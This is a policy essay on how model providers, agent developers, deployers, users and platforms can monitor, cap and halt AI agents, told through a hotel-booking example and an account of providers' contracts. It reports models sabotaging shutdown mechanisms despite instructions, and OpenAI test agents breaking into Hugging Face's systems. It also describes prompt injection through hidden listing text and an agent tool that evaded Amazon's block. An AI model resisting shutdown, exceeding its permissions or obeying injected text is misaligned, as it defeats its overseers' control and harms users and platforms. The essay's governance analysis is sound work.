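# Who should monitor, limit and stop AI agents acting on other companies' platforms

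## Who are the parties, and what can each of them see, limit and stop?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by acting on software, websites or accounts. Most agents run on the same large language models as chatbots. A chatbot shows the model's text to a person, who decides whether to act on it, whereas an agent's software turns the text into clicks, form entries, file changes and payments. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), describes an agent that books travel by searching booking sites, comparing prices with the user's stored preferences, and paying with a saved card. Since early 2025, Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft have built agents into browsers and apps.

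AI agents often act on sites that belong to other companies. A hotel-booking site, for example, did not build the agent that uses it or choose the agent's model, and may have no contract with the companies that did. If the agent does something its user never wanted, several companies and at least one person had some control over what happened, and each can blame another. Much of the vocabulary for working out who is responsible comes from two papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) covers how outsiders could learn who uses agents, where, how and for what. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers the shared technical systems, outside the agent itself, that could shape how it deals with everyone else.

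### One booking, five parties

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book a hotel room in New York for under $250, and the agent books a non-refundable room for $600. Five parties are involved in that booking.

The model provider trained the language model and offers it to others, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The agent developer built the product around the model: the software that feeds it web pages and carries out its replies. The user is the traveller, who gave the task and the access. The platform is the booking site. Between developer and user there may also be a deployer, a business or other organisation that puts the agent to work under its own authority. If the traveller's employer supplies the agent for business trips, the employer is the deployer; if the traveller signed up privately, there may be none. (Chan and his co-authors use "deployer" differently, for the company that runs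 the agent and serves it to users. In a consumer product that is usually the agent developer.)

One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and also sells agents that run on them. In other cases different companies hold the roles, but only a few supply the models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Three providers therefore supply the models for almost the whole sample, including products they did not design, used by customers they do not deal with directly.

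### Monitoring, capping and halting

Monitoring an agent means observing what it does, either live or later from a record. Capping it means limiting in advance what it can do, for example with a spending ceiling, a list of permitted sites or a maximum number of requests per minute. Halting it means stopping it after it has started.

A party that can monitor, limit or stop an agent often cannot do all three. A bank that enforces a $300 limit on the traveller's card would decline a $600 charge without knowing that an agent exists, so it limits the agent without monitoring it. The booking site can refuse any reservation, but it has no obvious reason to refuse one for $600, since selling such reservations is its business. An employer who reads the agent's log the next morning can monitor what it did, but by then can do little to limit or stop it.

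Caps and halts also differ in timing. A cap works without anyone watching, but a halt works only if a person or program notices the problem in time. Chan and colleagues warned in the visibility paper that an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession before a human notices any of them. For a purchase that takes seconds, a stop button is therefore nearly useless, and protection comes almost entirely from the cap. Longer tasks can leave enough time for a halt. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has dealt with halting machines from escalators to AI, cites an experiment on agents that gradually crossed a limit through steps that each looked sensible. A simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they occurred.

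A company can monitor activity as it happens, keep records to review later, or do both. Chan and colleagues compare a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message immediately, with a chat log, which keeps it for later. Some cloud companies offer business customers a service that screens for abuse in real time and stores no lasting record. A provider working this way might catch a crude misuse of its model as it happens but be unable, a week later, to reconstruct how a request for a room under $250 led to a $600 booking.

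### From the instruction to the booking

A model cannot book anything itself. Perez explains that a model asked to send an email produces a request, and whether the email is sent depends on the program that holds the email account. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, describes an action as a series of hand-offs, each of which the receiving side can decline.

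In the hotel case, the traveller types a request into the agent software, which adds the dates, the page now open and a list of the tools it can operate, then sends everything to the model. The model can decline to answer; otherwise it returns text that includes a proposed action, such as opening a listing or pressing a button. The agent software carries out or blocks the action according to rules its developer wrote. The platform's servers receive the resulting request, check the login and the card, and accept or refuse it. The agent software receives the new page and sends it to the model, and the process repeats until the booking is complete.

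In Burgess's account, the model keeps no memory between these exchanges, so the $250 limit reaches it on the tenth round only if the agent software sends it again. The error may have arisen because the model misread a price, the software dropped the limit when shortening a long history, or the site showed one price in its listing and another at checkout. The traveller would see the same result whichever party was at fault.

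Burgess concludes that because the receiver at each hand-off in his chain is free to refuse, responsibility lies with whoever accepted, and ultimately with the agent's owner. The chain is useful for showing where refusal is possible, but it doesn't settle who is to blame, because a party that is free to refuse may have no reason to. A booking site that receives a request for a $600 room, for example, can't tell from the request that the guest wanted to spend less than half that.

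The limit in the traveller's instruction is not a real cap either, because it is only part of the text the model processes, and models do not reliably follow instructions, even emphatic ones. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Those tests were contrived, and in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown at a rate of roughly 16%. But in the hotel booking, the model could exceed the limit simply by misreading the instruction. A real cap has to be set in the agent software's own code, in the credential, or on the card, where the model's text cannot change it.

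Someone can also cause the error deliberately, through prompt injection, which is text placed in a page, message or file that an agent mistakes for an instruction. It works because the traveller's request and the contents of the web page reach the model together, as text, and nothing reliably marks which words carry the traveller's authority. A hotelier could add a line to a listing stating that the guest has approved any price, in white letters on a white background so that the traveller would never see it. The platform would be hosting the line without having written it. Chan and colleagues give more serious examples in the infrastructure paper, including an attacker who uses an injected instruction to drain the user's bank account. They expect purpose-built entrances for agents to offer attackers fewer openings than ordinary web pages do, though injected text would still get through. What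 an injection can achieve depends on what the agent has permission to do, so caps limit the damage from attacks as well as from mistakes.

### Four places to run an agent

What a party can do depends heavily on where the agent's software runs and whose login it uses, so one can infer a good deal from the architecture even though vendors publish little about their safety arrangements. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.

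In the first case, the agent works inside the traveller's own browser, either as an extension or because the browser is itself the agent, as with Perplexity's Comet. The traveller is already signed in to the booking site, and the agent uses that open session, so it can do anything there that the traveller could. The logs are split among the browser, which keeps a history; the model provider, which receives the page content that the software sends for processing; the developer, which has what passes through its servers; and the platform, which records a visit that looks like any other from this customer. The session has no spending limit of its own, so the only firm limits are the one on the card and a rule in the agent software, such as a compulsory pause before payment. The traveller can stop the agent by closing the browser, and the developer can stop it by cutting off the online service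 it depends on. The platform can end the session, but this signs out the traveller as well as the agent.

When the browser runs on the developer's servers, most of the ability to see, limit and stop the agent shifts to the developer. The traveller can watch through a window on the screen or do something else, and shutting the laptop may not stop the agent. The developer can keep a complete log of every page, click and exchange with the model. The signed-in session is also on the developer's machine, so the traveller has in effect handed over a working login, and can take it back only by signing out other devices or changing the password at the booking site. The developer can easily build a spending limit, because its code can read the checkout total before it allows the last click. It also holds the main stop control, and the traveller's stop button is a feature it chose to supply. The platform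 sees visits from a data centre and can block those addresses, but doing so also turns away every customer of that developer.

In the third arrangement, the agent uses the platform's application programming interface (API), which is built for software rather than for people. The platform sets the terms of access. Its best tool is the delegated credential, a digital permission that lets an agent act for a user within set limits and that the user or platform can withdraw. OAuth, a widely used framework for this, gives an outside program limited access to an account without exposing the password. The platform can log every call made with the credential, and the developer or deployer can log what the agent does before and after those calls. If the platform has built in such a limit, the credential can also cap spending, so that the site rejects the $600 room even if the model selects it. The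 traveller or the platform can cancel the credential without disabling the traveller's ordinary login. Chan and colleagues extend this idea to an "agent channel", a separate route for agent traffic that a service could close during an attack without locking out its human customers.

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024 as a common way to connect models to outside tools and data, at first had no authorisation system of its own. Later versions added one based on OAuth, but Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the protocol still treats authorisation as optional and that implementation has been uneven.

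In the fourth arrangement, the traveller downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and runs it with agent software on a home computer. That computer holds the login, the stop control, any logs the software keeps and any spending limit the traveller has set. The model provider cannot see what the agent does or recall the copy. Chan and colleagues say that no intermediary can monitor agents of this kind, and they look instead to reports from the people and businesses the agents affect. In an earlier paper, they suggested that cloud companies might notice very large deployments and that platforms could turn away agents that carry no identification. Neither measure would help much with a single hotel booking, because it uses too little computing to stand out on anyone's bill and, as that paper acknowledges, an agent can skip the API and use the website as a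 person would.

An agent that runs on open-source software may still depend on a model provider. If a user runs OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, on their own machine but connects it to a hosted model, the provider of that model can refuse service.

The table sets out what the five parties can do across these arrangements.

| Party | Monitor | Cap | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text into and out of its hosted model; nothing once a user runs a downloaded copy | Usage limits for each customer; a price limit only if it also builds the agent | Can stop answering or suspend a customer; cannot recall requests already sent |
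| Agent developer | Nearly everything in a browser it hosts; only what passes through its servers if the agent runs in the user's browser | Spending rules, permitted sites and approval steps, all in its own code | Can shut down a hosted agent; can disable a local one only if it relies on the developer's servers |
| Deployer | Its own systems, and the logs the developer gives it | Budgets, staff permissions, company cards | Can withdraw the agent's accounts, cards and credentials |
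| User | The screen and the account, when present | Card limits, and the settings the product offers | Can close a local agent, press a supplied stop button, change a password or withdraw a credential |
| Platform | Every request to its own site; not the instruction behind it | Limits on accounts and request rates, and on any credential it issues | Can refuse a request, end a session or cancel a credential; cannot stop work elsewhere |

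### What each party is missing

The booking went wrong because the number in the traveller's instruction did not match the number on the site's checkout page. Before payment, the two numbers appeared together only in the agent software and in the text it sent to the model.

A model provider may therefore have had both numbers on its servers. But it had them as text, among a vast amount of other text, and it learns what happened in the world only from what the agent software reports back. It has no way to tell whether the hotel honoured the booking or whether the card payment later failed. Chan and colleagues describe a worse case, in which one agent passes infectious code or a malicious prompt to a second, and the company running the first does not observe what the second does next.

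According to the visibility paper, the company that runs an agent can generally see all of its outputs, while a service on which the agent acts sees only those addressed to it. The booking site receives a name, dates and a card number. It may not learn that software filled in the form, since Staufer and colleagues found that most agents do not by default disclose to third parties that they are AI. A platform may also see what an agent does without knowing where it came from. In July 2026, Perez recounts, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents.

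Only the user knows for certain what the instruction meant, but the user is likely to be away while the agent works, because delegating a task frees them to do something else. Staufer and colleagues single out browser-based agents as riskier partly because they can run in the background and start automatically when triggered, with nobody at the screen.

Knowledge of the technology is also scattered among the parties. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the company that trained a model knows its limitations and known ways of failing, but not how others will use it. The firms that adapt the model for a particular purpose are often smaller and less technically capable. The user understands the purpose best but may never have heard of the failures. A deployer that wants to check for itself has little information to work with. *Regulating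 AI Agents* (2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act expects firms that build systems on a model to oversee them closely, but does not require model providers to disclose enough for them to do so.

One answer is to give each party a way to get information the others hold. Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, which are attached to an agent's requests and show that an agent is involved. Fuller versions also show which agent it is and who is behind it. The infrastructure paper adds identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats two such measures as foundational when agents work across organisations: a log of the full chain of actions and hand-offs, and identifiers fine enough to tell one running copy of an agent from another. With both in place, the booking site could have traced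 the $600 reservation to one agent, and the agent's developer could have looked up the $250.

Chan and his co-authors raise the privacy objection themselves. Once agents handle a person's shopping, correspondence and health appointments, a complete record of the agent's activity is close to a complete record of the person's life. They suggest giving each party the least detail that its legitimate purpose needs, and making identifiable logs available to those who show a compelling need. That seems right for the hotel, because a booking site can take a reservation without reading the guest's instructions, as long as it has someone to ask when a reservation goes wrong. But this would explain the loss without preventing it. To prevent it, a party must hold both numbers before the payment goes through, which in the first two arrangements points to the agent software.

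### Stopping, withdrawing access and undoing

Suppose somebody does notice, a moment after the agent software has sent the booking request. "Stop it" could then mean at least three things.

Stopping an agent could mean stopping the machinery it runs on. Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the agent program's connections to tools and services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. Different companies usually control these, and halting any one of them stops the agent only partially. Suppose the agent is making a booking. If the provider stops the model, it produces no new text, but a booking request already sent is still on its way. If someone cuts the connection to the booking site, the program may retry or find another site. If someone shuts down the program's server, the program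 can start again elsewhere.

Cutting off access to a model can also affect far too many people. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. On a smaller scale, a provider that suspends an agent developer's account to stop one bad agent cuts off all of that developer's users.

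The second meaning is withdrawing the agent's authority, which leaves the software running but without the permissions it needs to act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal and technical framework for agents, makes revocation its "kill switch". Cancelling an agent's authority cancels every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents, and the effect does not depend entirely, if at all, on the agent's cooperation. This is clearly better than hunting for each running process, because even a sub-agent that nobody knows about loses its access. But revocation works only if the access came through credentials that someone can trace and cancel. It therefore suits the API arrangement well, but not an agent that borrowed an open browser session, because that agent acts through the traveller's own login and has no separate credentials to cancel.

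Access to any stop control also needs to be restricted, because a control that anyone can trigger can be used to attack the user. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

The third meaning is putting things back. Neither kind of stop does this, because the reservation already exists and the charge has gone through. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for reversing an agent's action: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person the agent acts for already has the power to restore it without anyone else's intervention, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The hotel booking may meet the first condition, since the traveller's records can show the position before the purchase. It fails the second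 because the money comes back only if the hotel, the site or the bank agrees. It fails the third because the hotel has received the reservation and may have turned another guest away. A refund would therefore compensate the traveller rather than reverse the booking, and getting one depends on the booking terms and the card network's rules.

Actions of this sort make up a sizeable part of what agents can do. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes, from tools that leave nothing to undo to tools whose effects nobody can reverse. Of the 203 tools outside the safest class, they put 115 in the irreversible class. These labels are drafts and should carry only moderate weight. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, his ratings matched the draft labels in 75 of 148 cases. In 67 of the other 73, though, he placed the tool in a less recoverable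 class than the draft had.

Chan and colleagues compare the ability to undo an agent's actions with banks' power to void fraudulent payments, and warn of moral hazard. If reversal is easy, developers have less reason to build good oversight and users have less reason to pay attention, while whoever operates the refunds bears the expense. As a remedy, they suggest insurance premiums or deductibles that leave part of the loss with the people who could have prevented it.

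## What do model providers promise to do, and what do they leave to customers?

Under the contracts now in force, customers bear most of the loss from an agent's mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three companies whose models run almost all widely used agents, each have separate terms for consumers and businesses, plus a usage policy that sets rules on what customers may do with the models. Some clauses place duties on the customer, and others allow the provider to act, for example by suspending an account. Only a few require the provider to do anything. Those few matter most for oversight, because a provider that is allowed but not required to stop an agent can leave it running without breaking a promise.

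### What users agree to

Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026, version of 13 November) sets out most plainly who is responsible for what. It covers "dots", OpenAI's name for its autonomous agents, and related features. Users choose what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and they are responsible for what it does and shares on their behalf. They must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting clear instructions and limits and reviewing the agent's actions. They are also responsible for its purchases, and must give it purchase guidance, monitor their accounts and promptly raise any errors with the bank or payment provider.

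The traveller who asked for a room under $250 gave purchase guidance, but is still responsible for the $600 charge under section 14. The traveller's next step is to call the bank. In section 14, OpenAI does not promise a pause before payment or an investigation of what went wrong. Separate terms apply to payments through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's own payment feature. It is also unclear how much oversight would have been enough. A user might reasonably think that a hotel booking requires only a glance at the confirmation email, and learn afterwards that it required watching the checkout page. The evidence on whether people can supervise agents this closely is not encouraging.

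ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded these responsibilities as new on 30 September 2026. By then, OpenAI had offered agents for more than a year. Its earlier guidance, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), dated 17 July, restricted the product to adults and prohibited automated stock trading. It also prohibited automated decisions made without human involvement in areas such as credit and housing. It gave no advice on supervising a purchase.

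Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (effective 8 October 2025) have much the same effect in fewer words. They make the user responsible for all "Actions", defined as steps the service takes on the user's behalf. Users also acknowledge that Actions may not work as intended and that they should not rely on one without independently confirming its accuracy. This is sensible advice for a chatbot's answer, but users can confirm a booking only after the money has been spent.

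Business customers take on similar duties. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to 17 June 2025, the customer must work out where human review is appropriate before using the model's outputs, and is responsible for all activity under its account. The review clause covers outputs rather than actions, which makes sense because a business that buys access to the model usually supplies the agent software. Section 14 of OpenAI's Service Terms makes no exception for businesses, and those terms prevail wherever they conflict with a customer's main agreement. Businesses do get better tools than consumers, since ChatGPT Enterprise administrators may be able to see logs of how their staff use the product and can suspend an individual's access.

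### Where the usage policies require a human

Both companies rewrote their usage policies in autumn 2026, and both now require human involvement in some tasks. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, prohibit automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These include transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or other consequential interests, in areas such as employment, insurance and financial activities. The November 2025 version referred to high-stakes decisions instead. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) calls the change a clarification, but it is a substantial change for agents. Under the old wording, a customer could have argued that refusing someone a loan needed human review because it is a decision, but that transferring someone's savings did not because it is an action.

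Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November. The earlier announcement, *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), said the company had added examples of how its rules apply because Claude had taken on longer and more independent work over the year. The policy requires a qualified person to review "high-risk" recommendations in eleven areas, including law, medicine, credit, housing and employment, before anyone relies on them as advice or carries them out as decisions. It exempts carrying out a decision that a person has already made. An agent that transfers its user's savings on instruction therefore probably needs human review under OpenAI's rule and probably doesn't under Anthropic's. A hotel booking most likely falls outside both.

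The main rule for agents in general in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is that users are responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with the policy, including when those agents act through browsers, tools and connected systems. "Users" means everyone who submits anything to the model, from a software company to that company's own customers. If an employer supplies a travel agent built by a start-up on Claude, the start-up, the employer and the traveller may all be users. Anthropic can hold any of them to the policy, but the rule doesn't specify which of them should monitor the agent when it reaches the checkout page.

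Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists things that people must not do with agents, such as overwhelming servers with traffic, running influence operations, or getting into another person's account with stored credentials. It has no guidance on who should monitor an agent or how to stop one.

Anthropic has spelled out all three oversight duties in one setting, where the model controls equipment that could injure someone, such as a vehicle or a factory press. It requires a qualified individual who can observe the equipment and stop it at any time. Limits on speed, force or temperature must sit in the equipment or in a controller "independent of model output", and the equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. These are good rules, but the customer has to provide the monitor, the limits and the stop mechanism, and the rules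 don't apply to software that spends money. A comparable rule for purchases would put the $250 limit on the card or in the agent software's code, and would specify what happens to a half-finished booking when the model stops responding.

### Powers the providers keep

Providers give themselves broad powers to intervene. Anthropic's Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring, and if the company suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or terminate the customer's access. Automatic safeguards may also block a response as the model produces it. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access if it reasonably believes it must do so to protect its service, its users "or anyone else", which is broad enough to include a hotel that has no contract with OpenAI.

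Consumers have little protection against these powers. Anthropic may suspend a consumer's access at any time without notice. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January 2026, give three main grounds for suspension (a breach of the rules, a legal requirement, or a risk of harm to anyone) and allow an appeal. Business customers have slightly more protection. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to give them written notice of a suspension, but accepts no liability for any resulting losses. It can also require a business to answer reasonable requests for information, including about its identity and its use of the model.

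Broad discretion is useful because a provider that notices an agent emptying bank accounts shouldn't have to wait thirty days for the customer to remedy a breach. But none of these clauses requires the provider to detect such behavior, or to act within any particular time after detecting it. OpenAI is explicit about this for apps, which connect ChatGPT to outside services and let it, for example, request a table on a restaurant's website. OpenAI "may (but will have no obligation to)" review, refuse or remove apps, and the user is solely responsible for actions taken through them. The restaurant can report a problem, but has no right to an answer under these terms.

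### What the providers bind themselves to do

So far the providers' side looks nearly empty, and that isn't quite fair. Both companies do accept obligations, some of them valuable.

Model providers promise the most to business customers. Anthropic promises to keep their content confidential, not to train models on it, and to comply with the laws that apply to providing the service. OpenAI's *Business Terms* included a paragraph of security duties, among them a process for logging and for responding to incidents. OpenAI has since replaced those terms with a Services Agreement, dated 1 December 2025 on ConductAtlas. These clauses protect the customer's data and the provider's own systems, so an agent could spend $600 on the wrong room without anyone breaching them.

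Both companies also commit to reporting child sexual abuse material. Anthropic writes that it "will report" to the authorities when it detects such material, and OpenAI's wording is similarly firm. This is the clearest case in either usage policy of monitoring that leads to a definite duty to act, although the duty begins only once the company has detected something. It shows that the companies can write such a duty when they choose to.

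OpenAI's older Business Terms included a warranty that the services would conform in all material respects to their documentation. If the documentation described a confirmation step before every purchase and the agent skipped it, a business customer might have had a claim. Consumers have no equivalent warranty, because OpenAI and Anthropic both provide their consumer services "as is", and Anthropic's terms add that it may remove features. The providers therefore don't promise consumers a confirmation step or a stop button, and could remove either in the next update.

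In these documents, neither company commits to monitoring an agent on somebody else's site, limiting its spending, or stopping it when something goes wrong. Both companies state in their usage policies that they monitor for misuse, but they don't specify what share of activity they examine, how quickly they respond, or what they owe to someone harmed by a case they missed.

### Who pays, according to the contracts

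Two kinds of clause determine how much a provider could lose. A liability cap sets the most the provider will pay the customer. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's costs when an outsider sues.

| Contract | Version | Most the provider will pay the customer | When the customer covers the provider | When the provider covers the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | 1 January 2026 | The greater of 12 months' fees or $100 | Only if the customer is a business or organisation | Never |
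| Anthropic, consumer | 8 October 2025 | The greater of 6 months' fees or $100 | Any claim related to use of the service or its actions | Never |
| OpenAI, business | Older terms, since replaced | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | Breaches, inputs, and the customer's own applications | Intellectual property claims |
| Anthropic, business | 17 June 2025 | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | Inputs, and breaches of the usage policy | Intellectual property claims |

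If the traveller had paid $20 a month for the agent for a year, they could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, against an overcharge of $350. On a free plan, the cap would be $100 with either provider. To recover anything, the traveller would first have to show that the provider is liable, though the contract already makes the transaction the traveller's responsibility. Anthropic's consumer terms go further and exclude even direct damages, so the cap applies only if that exclusion fails. These limits hold only as far as the law permits, and some jurisdictions don't permit them.

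The consumer contracts differ more on indemnities than on liability caps. Under Anthropic's terms, an individual agrees to cover the company's losses and legal fees from claims related to the agent's actions. OpenAI asks for this only from businesses and organisations. If a hotelier sued Anthropic over many false reservations made by an agent, a private user of Claude could in principle have to pay for the company's defence, though Anthropic seems unlikely to pursue an ordinary customer for this.

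Providers' indemnities for business customers date from the chatbot years and cover the risk that a model's text or images might infringe someone's copyright, which is the wrong risk for agents. OpenAI excludes beta services from any indemnity, which matters for agents because companies often release new features as previews. Anthropic also requires its business customers to defend it against third-party claims related to their inputs, which the contract defines as whatever the customer or its users submit to the service. An agent's software submits every page it visits. On a literal reading, a line of hidden text that a hotelier planted in a listing becomes the customer's input, and the customer must defend Anthropic if the agent follows it and an outsider sues.

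Some platforms do have a contract with the provider. Shops that supply product listings for use in ChatGPT accept OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which cap OpenAI's total liability at $1,000 and require the merchant to indemnify OpenAI. That limit would cover one bad hotel booking, but not a fault repeated across a few hundred orders before anyone noticed.

### What enforcement looks like from outside

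Providers may do much more than their contracts promise, and Anthropic publishes some evidence that it does. In its 2026 policy announcement, Anthropic reported that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, and it rewrote its rules on deceptive campaigns partly in response. Someone was evidently watching closely enough to recognise these operations. A model provider is well placed to catch this kind of misuse because it may receive all of a network's requests, even when the fake accounts post on many different platforms.

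Published numbers are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, in which requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%, or about five conversations. Such requests therefore appear rare, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be double or half that. The figure is weak evidence about agents, because the analysis counted what people asked for in conversations, and an agent can do harm while carrying out a request that breaks no rule, such as "Book me a room under $250."

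Usage policies forbid certain purposes, so providers enforce them by looking for people with bad purposes. A well-meaning user whose agent misreads a price or obeys an injected instruction hasn't violated the policy. It would help to know how often agents exceeded their instructions, and how often the provider or developer stopped them in time. Outsiders can't learn this from developers' disclosures, which left more than half of the safety entries in the 2025 AI Agent Index blank.

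### Is the split a fair one?

The providers have a reasonable case, because they sell a general-purpose tool and whether a given use is safe depends on facts that only the customer has. For example, Anthropic's review requirement calls for a qualified person to check a recommendation before it reaches a patient or a loan applicant. That check happens in a clinic or a bank, and the model receives no information about it. Reed and colleagues described this gap in knowledge.

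Closer monitoring would also reduce privacy, as Chan and colleagues warned. Customers have strong views about this, and the contracts reflect them. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let consumers choose whether the company may use their conversations to improve its models and its safeguards against scams and abuse. If they agree, the company stores the conversations for five years. The change did not apply to business customers.

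The argument about purpose is weaker than it looks, because providers do find out what customers are doing when they think it worth the trouble. According to the changelog in its usage policies, OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. It still requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement work, and since 20 November 2026 for intermediaries that resell direct access to its models. Anthropic runs verification programmes for customers who want looser safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Reviewing every small developer again would be slow and expensive, and might not be worth it, but the expense could be justified for, say, agents that move money for thousands of people.

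The privacy argument is also incomplete, because it applies to monitoring but hardly at all to caps. A provider that also builds the agent and runs its browser, as OpenAI or Anthropic may, could promise a working spending limit without learning anything new about the customer.

The critics' strongest argument is that only the provider can change the model. A user can write clearer instructions and a deployer can tighten permissions, but neither can retrain a model that misreads prices or obeys text hidden in a web page. If the same defect affects a million users, then under the contracts, each of them is responsible for watching for it, while the provider has not promised to fix it. In its older Business Terms, OpenAI expressly declined to promise that it would correct defects. Yet OpenAI justifies barring customers from using its outputs to train rival models by saying that capable models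 need "safeguards proportionate to the risks they pose" before anyone deploys them. It makes no corresponding promise to its customers.

The two sides are mostly talking about different failures. If a clinic lets an agent send out diagnoses that no doctor has read, the clinic made that choice and Anthropic could hardly have prevented it. If an agent exceeds a clear spending limit, the customer has done what section 14 asks, and the fault lies in the model or the software around it. Current contracts treat both failures the same way, but the providers' arguments justify that treatment only in the clinic's case.

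### When anyone can download the model

Nearly all the powers described above work by withholding a service, so they don't apply to an agent that runs on a downloaded copy of the model.

OpenAI licenses the software that customers install on their own machines only for use with its services, forbids redistribution, and requires customers to delete every copy when the agreement ends. A customer who kept a copy would gain little, since the software depends on a service that OpenAI can switch off. A downloaded model, by contrast, runs without its publisher's service. The publisher can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but to enforce it, the publisher would first have to learn of a breach on a computer that sends it no data, and then go to court.

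The publisher of such a model therefore does almost all of its oversight before release. It can test how the model behaves as an agent, train it to resist injected instructions, leave out capabilities it considers too dangerous, or decide not to publish the weights at all. After release it can issue a better version, but nobody has to install it. If another company hosts the model and sells access to it, that company has most of the practical powers that the publisher gave up. If the traveller runs the model at home, the only remaining checks on a $600 booking are the traveller, the card issuer and the booking site.

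## What may platforms demand of agents, and can they enforce it?

A booking site can make demands of an agent through its own terms of use and through code on its servers, which every booking request must reach. It can do this even though it is not a party to OpenAI's or Anthropic's contracts with their customers. But the terms bind only people who agreed to them, and the code works only on requests that the site can recognise as an agent's. Amazon ran into both limits in the leading court case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

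### What five platforms ask for

Platforms differ widely in how they treat agents, and their terms often predate the agents now using them.

| Platform | Terms | Position on agents | Separate interface for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (shop) | Conditions of Use, with agent terms in place by autumn 2025 | Must identify themselves and accept Amazon's decisions about access | For affiliates and sellers, but not for ordinary shopping |
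| eBay (marketplace) | User Agreement effective 20 February 2026 | Banned without eBay's express permission | Yes, with purchasing reserved for approved partners |
| LinkedIn (social network) | User Agreement effective 3 November 2025 | Bots and other unauthorised automation banned | Mostly for approved partners |
| GitHub (code host) | Terms of Service, in wording from at least November 2020 | No mention of AI agents; automated accounts allowed if a human answers for them | Yes, open to all users |
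| Slack (workplace messaging) | API terms effective 29 May 2025 | Outside software allowed through the API, with limits on copying data | Yes |

Amazon's rules are the most specific. According to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, they cover any software that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously on Amazon's services. The software must declare that it is an agent in its user-agent string, the text that identifies a program to a website. It may not imitate human behaviour or bypass CAPTCHAs (the puzzles sites use to tell people from programs), and it must answer truthfully if Amazon checks whether it is human. ConductAtlas lists no matching clause at any of the 352 platforms it compares.

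An agent that identifies itself may still be refused access. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) insisted that agents also respect any decision Amazon makes about what they do in its store.

eBay's ban names "buy-for-me agents" and any process that tries to place orders without human review. For the traveller's hotel room, a rule like this would put a person in front of the checkout page before the $600 left the account. But eBay has no way to know whether anyone looked, and an agent that can fill in a form can also click "confirm".

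GitHub handles responsibility better than the others. A human has to open each machine account, accept the terms on its behalf and answer for what it does. The rule works whether a simple script or an advanced AI agent operates the account, because GitHub only needs to know whom to contact.

None of the five platforms promises in these terms to monitor agents or to stop one that goes wrong. Like the model providers, they reserve the power to suspend accounts but accept no duty to use it. This is understandable, because a shop that promised to catch such agents would take on losses caused by software it never chose. Still, Amazon justifies its identification rule partly as a way to protect customers, yet the clause does not oblige it to protect them once an agent has identified itself.

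### How Amazon and Perplexity ended up in court

Perplexity, the AI search company, was already buying goods on Amazon for its customers in November 2024. Its "Buy with Pro" feature placed the orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. When Amazon objected, Kaba writes, Perplexity stopped and agreed to keep agents out of the store until the companies had settled terms.

Perplexity then released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant. Amazon noticed the agent in early August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it, but Perplexity refused. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September,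 sent Kaba's letter on 31 October, and sued on 4 November.

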